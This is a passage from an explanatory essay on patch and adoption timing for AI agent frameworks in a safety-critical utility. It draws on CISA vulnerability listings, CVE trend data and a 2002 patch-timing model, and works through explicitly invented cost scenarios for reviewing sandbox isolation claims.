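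Upgrading promptly would have helped only with that flaw. In early August, CISA listed another, which ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes as affecting versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, so a team that had moved to the repaired version 1.9.1 in July was still exposed. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* advises users to update immediately.

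These entries are evidence that attackers exploit known flaws in agent software, but none describes a sandbox escape. They don't include the number of installations attacked, so the distributor can't use them to calculate a monthly chance of harm. The distributor's host is also harder to reach than a Langflow server open to the internet.

The three-day deadline in July followed a June directive in which CISA (2026) told federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, depending on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the next scheduled major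 upgrade.

The directive doesn't bind an electricity distributor, although CISA encourages others to follow it. An agency that takes a system off the internet may get a different deadline, because the risk has changed. Similarly, a distributor that disconnects its agent's host from other networks could make time for a review that it otherwise couldn't wait for.

### More flaws, but no faster attacks so far

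Delay would become more harmful if vendors disclosed more flaws and attackers kept up. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared such expectations with a decade of public records. Their survey includes data up to early November 2026 and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Organisations published 89,749 CVE records between January and October 2026, more than double the 39,638 published in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Two-thirds of the increase in records came from six issuers, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel, so disclosures about agent frameworks may not have grown at the same rate.

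The time taken to fix flaws and the time taken to attack them have not changed noticeably. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It reached 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only 28 cases over six weeks. For flaws that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of being recorded, the median time from record to listing has been two to five days in every year since 2022.

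Two to five days is much shorter than any review described so far. But the figure leaves out every flaw that attackers ignored or took longer to use, so it measures only how fast the early attacks came and can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is. Many organisations are also slow to repair flaws for reasons unrelated to reviews. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report in which organisations had fully repaired only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025.

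CISA warned in June that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. In demonstrations, AI models have already built working attacks from published fixes within hours. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why the records don't show this yet, and the records fit both. The first is that defenders have kept up with the extra flaws. The second is that few attackers use AI this way so far, or that lists such as CISA's miss it when they do. If the second is right, the harm from delay could rise quickly, and a distributor that set its rule using last year's figures might not notice.

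### A patch-timing model from 2002

System administrators faced a similar choice long before agent frameworks existed. In 2002, a security patch could break a working server, but leaving it out could let an attacker in. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, advised installing a patch at the earliest time *t* at which

*p*(bad patch, *t*) × cost of recovery + cost of installing ≤ *p*(break-in, *t*) × cost of the break-in.

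The expected cost of installing a patch falls over time because other users install it and report any problems. The expected cost of leaving it out rises as attack tools spread. The best time to install the patch is when the two costs are equal.

Beattie and colleagues then looked for bad patches among 136 catalogued flaws from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had released patches for 112 of the flaws and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). The median time before a vendor announced a problem was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500. New problems became rarer after about 10 days and again after about 30, so Beattie and colleagues suggested patching at one of those two points. They acknowledged that, with so few cases, the two points might be due to chance.

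Security updates still go wrong, though probably less often. Lbath and colleagues cite one study in which 3% of automated security updates broke the receiving project's build, and another in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely. Neither study measured quite the same thing as Beattie and colleagues.

Their model doesn't apply directly to isolation, because everyday use rarely exposes a false claim. In the earlier calculation, a clean report from a review lowered the chance of a false claim from 30% to about 11%. Waiting without a review would mostly postpone the risk.

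### Twelve months at the distributor

The following figures are invented. The distributor has never used an agent and is considering version 4.0.

- The chance that the isolation claim is false is 30%.
- If it is false, the chance of a serious accident is 2% a month.
- An accident costs €20m, including compensation for injuries.
- A review takes two months, costs €60,000 and catches 70% of false claims, which the vendor then fixes.
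- The agent is worth €50,000 a month in saved time and shorter outages.

If the distributor adopts the version now, it runs the full risk for a year:

0.3 × 0.02 × 12 × €20m = €1.44m.

If it waits, it pays €60,000 for the review and loses two months of benefits, worth €100,000. It then runs the agent for ten months with the risk from the false claims that the reviewers missed:

€0.06m + €0.10m + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.02 × 10 × €20m = €0.52m.

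Waiting therefore saves €0.92m. Since most of this saving is avoided harm, it shrinks as the possible loss gets smaller. If an accident cost less than about €3m, adopting now would be cheaper.

The distributor could also adopt the version now and have it reviewed while in use. It could add outer containment, which in this example costs €40,000 and prevents 80% of the harm from a false claim. Or it could do without the agent.

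| Option | Fees | Forgone benefits | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | €0 | €0 | €1.44m | €1.44m |
| Adopt now, review alongside | €0.06m | €0 | €0.60m | €0.66m |
| Never adopt | €0 | €0.60m | €0 | €0.60m |
| Wait for the review | €0.06m | €0.10m | €0.36m | €0.52m |
| Outer containment, no review | €0.04m | €0 | €0.29m | €0.33m |
| Outer containment, wait for the review | €0.10m | €0.10m | €0.07m | €0.27m |
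| Outer containment, review alongside | €0.10m | €0 | €0.12m | €0.22m |

Adopting the agent now is so expensive that the distributor would be better off without it. Waiting is only €0.08m better than doing without the agent, so comparing waiting only with immediate adoption overstates the benefit of waiting.

The review also accounts for most of the saving. Running it alongside the agent cuts the cost from €1.44m to €0.66m, and holding the agent back until the result arrives saves only another €0.14m. Once the distributor has decided to pay for a review, it should wait for the result only if the expected harm from running the unreviewed version exceeds the benefit. In this example, the expected harm is €120,000 a month (0.3 × 0.02 × €20m) and the benefit is €50,000, so the distributor should wait. Outer containment reduces the expected harm to €24,000 a month, which is less than the benefit,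 so with containment in place the distributor should not wait.

A large safety benefit could also justify adopting now, even without containment or a review. The agent would have to be worth more than €510,000 a month, so on top of the €50,000, it would have to cut the monthly chance of a €20m accident by about 2.3 percentage points. That reduction is larger than the 2% monthly risk from a sandbox known to be broken. An agent that only drafts switching orders is unlikely to prevent that many accidents.

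People who object to putting a price on a death can compare accident rates instead. At first-year rates, the distributor would expect one accident every 14 years if it adopts now, one every 56 years if it waits, and one every 167 years with outer containment and a review alongside. A safety engineer might reject the first rate however much the agent saves. All these figures leave out accidents from badly drafted switching orders, because a secure sandbox wouldn't prevent them.

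### When the old version has a known flaw

Suppose the distributor already runs an older version that does the same work. It loses no benefits by waiting, but the old version has a known flaw with a 5% chance each month of causing the same €20m accident. Keeping it for two months adds 2 × 0.05 × €20m = €2m of expected harm. With the review fee and the new version's remaining risk included, waiting costs €2.42m. Upgrading now costs €1.44m without a review and €0.66m if the review runs at the same time.

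The new version has an expected accident rate of 0.6% a month before anyone reviews it (30% of 2%). The distributor should wait for the review if the old version's rate is lower than that. If the old version's rate is higher, which doesn't require a dramatic flaw, the distributor should upgrade now and have the review done while the new version is in use.

The distributor can avoid choosing between the two versions by switching the agent off during the review. It then loses two months of benefits, and waiting costs €0.52m, as in a first adoption. This resembles the instruction in CISA's catalogue for the July flaw in Langflow, under which agencies must apply the vendor's mitigations, or stop using the product if there are none.

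Beattie and colleagues left this option out of their model. In their view, a service that an organisation can do without for a while probably shouldn't be running at all, or should run only where a break-in would do little harm. This seems too strict for an agent that saves time in storms but that engineers can manage without for a season. It is still fair to ask the operations department whether the agent should be running, especially if nobody misses it.

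### Cheaper and faster reviews

AI systems can now find software flaws without human help, and most of the flaws they report are real. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricts to selected partners. Models that anyone can download have caught up within months. When a published tool used one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a production codebase, 94.5% of its reports were correct.

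Publicly available AI models should make source-code audits cheaper. Lbath and colleagues cite the security company RunSybil, which says it used such models to reproduce top results from a US government hacking contest for $600. The contest organisers had planted the flaws, so finding unknown ones in an agent framework may cost more.

But a precise tool can still miss many flaws. The 90.6% is the share of reported flaws that were real, whereas the 70% in the distributor's example is the share of false claims that a review catches. Lbath and colleagues measured precision because nobody knows how many flaws a system misses in real software. So if an AI system finds nothing, the distributor can't tell how much safer to consider the sandbox. Lbath and colleagues also excluded network configuration from their assessment, so the distributor would still need people to test its network path, perhaps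 with help from AI tools.

Lowering the review fee from €60,000 to €10,000 would only reduce the distributor's cost of waiting from €0.52m to €0.47m. A faster review could save far more. In the example with the known flaw, a two-week review would reduce the cost of waiting from €2.42m to €0.97m, which is less than the cost of upgrading without a review but more than the cost of upgrading with a review alongside.

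Fixing flaws may now take longer than finding them, but the example assumes the vendor immediately fixes everything the reviewers find. If the fix takes three and a half months, which is within the range that Lbath and colleagues found, the distributor has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of waiting that much longer. On average, this adds about €37,000 to the cost of delay in a first adoption, and €0.74m if the distributor keeps running the old version with the known flaw.

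Whether maintainers fix a flaw seems to depend partly on how they hear about it. Reports that outsiders sent in bulk led to fixes 5 to 26% of the time, compared with 58 to 94% in programmes that selected their reports carefully. Lbath and colleagues caution that these programmes also differed in other ways, such as the severity of the flaws. Still, vendors that scanned their own code shipped many times more fixes than before. The distributor might get more for its money by asking the vendor to run such a scan before each release and paying its own reviewers to test the isolation boundary.

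### Which guesses matter most

The weakest figures in the example are the chance that the claim is false and the monthly chance of harm, because no study has measured either for agent frameworks. The effect of outer containment is also a guess. The table shows the effect of changing these and a few other figures, starting each time from the first-adoption example, in which doing without the agent costs €0.60m.

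| What changes | Adopt now | Wait for the review | Outer containment alone | Outer containment, review alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €1.44m | €0.52m | €0.33m | €0.22m |
| Claim is false 10% of the time | €0.48m | €0.28m | €0.14m | €0.14m |
| Monthly chance of harm is 0.5% | €0.36m | €0.25m | €0.11m | €0.13m |
| Both of these | €0.12m | €0.19m | €0.06m | €0.11m |
| Review catches only 35% | €1.44m | €0.94m | €0.33m | €0.30m |
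| Containment prevents only 50% of the harm | €1.44m | €0.52m | €0.76m | €0.40m |
| Accident costs €100m | €7.20m | €1.96m | €1.48m | €0.70m |

Waiting is better than adopting now in every row except the one that lowers both uncertain chances. Lowering only one would reverse the result if the chance that the claim is false fell below about 4%, or if the monthly chance of harm fell below about 0.3%. The distributor doesn't need exact figures for this comparison, only some confidence that neither chance is that low.

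This comparison understates how much the quality of the review matters. If the review catches only 35% of false claims, perhaps because it leaves out half of the isolation boundary, waiting costs €0.94m, which is less than adopting now but more than never adopting the agent. Waiting costs less than never adopting only if the review catches more than about 63% of false claims.

Outer containment does well in most rows, but on its own it beats waiting for a review only if it stops at least about two-thirds of the harm. A barrier that shares a kernel or a password with the framework might not stop that much. The distributor should first test how much harm its barrier stops, since it can inspect that barrier more easily than the vendor's code.

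At a loss of €100m, which might represent several deaths in a hospital, all four options in the table cost more than doing without the agent. Only combining outer containment with waiting for the review comes out slightly cheaper, at €0.56m. At that loss, running an unreviewed version behind a good barrier for even two months costs more than it brings in. But the difference of €0.04m is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs, so it doesn't justify connecting the agent.

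Models like this one leave out a lot. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, who modelled when large organisations should patch, note that practical use typically requires more detail, such as how critical each component is. For the distributor, the most important omission may be the time of year. The agent's benefits and dangers are both concentrated in storms, so a two-month wait forgoes less benefit in a calm season than in winter, but adopting the agent in a calm season also does less harm. The distributor could use the calm months for the review and decide before the storms begin.

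### If every safety-critical team waited

Beattie and colleagues remark in a footnote that their advice to delay patching would work much less well if everyone took it, because nobody would be left to discover the bad patches. Waiting for a review may suit one distributor, but if all users of an agent framework waited, ordinary bugs would likewise surface later.

For isolation, this loss would probably be small, because everyday use exposes few gaps and a rule for safety-critical deployments would still let most users install new versions immediately. More people are also looking for flaws deliberately. Lbath and colleagues count 10,326 distinct finders credited in CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. But many of them may prefer to study well-known software rather than a small agent framework.

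Delaying security fixes would do more damage. If every utility took two months to install a published fix, attackers would know which flaw to exploit and roughly how long they had. A general rule would therefore need a waiver for security fixes, like the one in the distributor's own rule.

The rule would also give vendors a reason to commission reviews. If 20 distributors each pay €60,000 to review the same release, they spend €1.2m on largely the same work. A vendor that risked losing all 20 as customers could pay for one review and share the result before the release. Each distributor would then need to test only its own settings and network path. Since the vendor would be paying, the buyers would do well to agree on the scope among themselves and insist on seeing the full report.

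Small open-source projects may be unable to pay for a review. An audit costs very roughly $40,000, as estimated earlier from OSTIF's figures, and two volunteers maintaining a framework in their spare time could not afford even one a year. Safety-critical teams might then move to large vendors, whose products are not necessarily better isolated. If most utilities ended up on the same one or two frameworks, a single missed flaw could affect all of them.

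Free AI scans would solve only part of this problem, because somebody has to read the results and write the repairs. In 2025, only about 5% of the reports sent to curl, a widely used data-transfer program, were valid. The reports have improved since then, but volunteers still have to fix the flaw described in each valid one. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on review and patches than on finding more flaws, although they haven't tested this advice. A distributor that depends on a volunteer project could follow it by paying for the review and for the maintainers' time to make the repairs.
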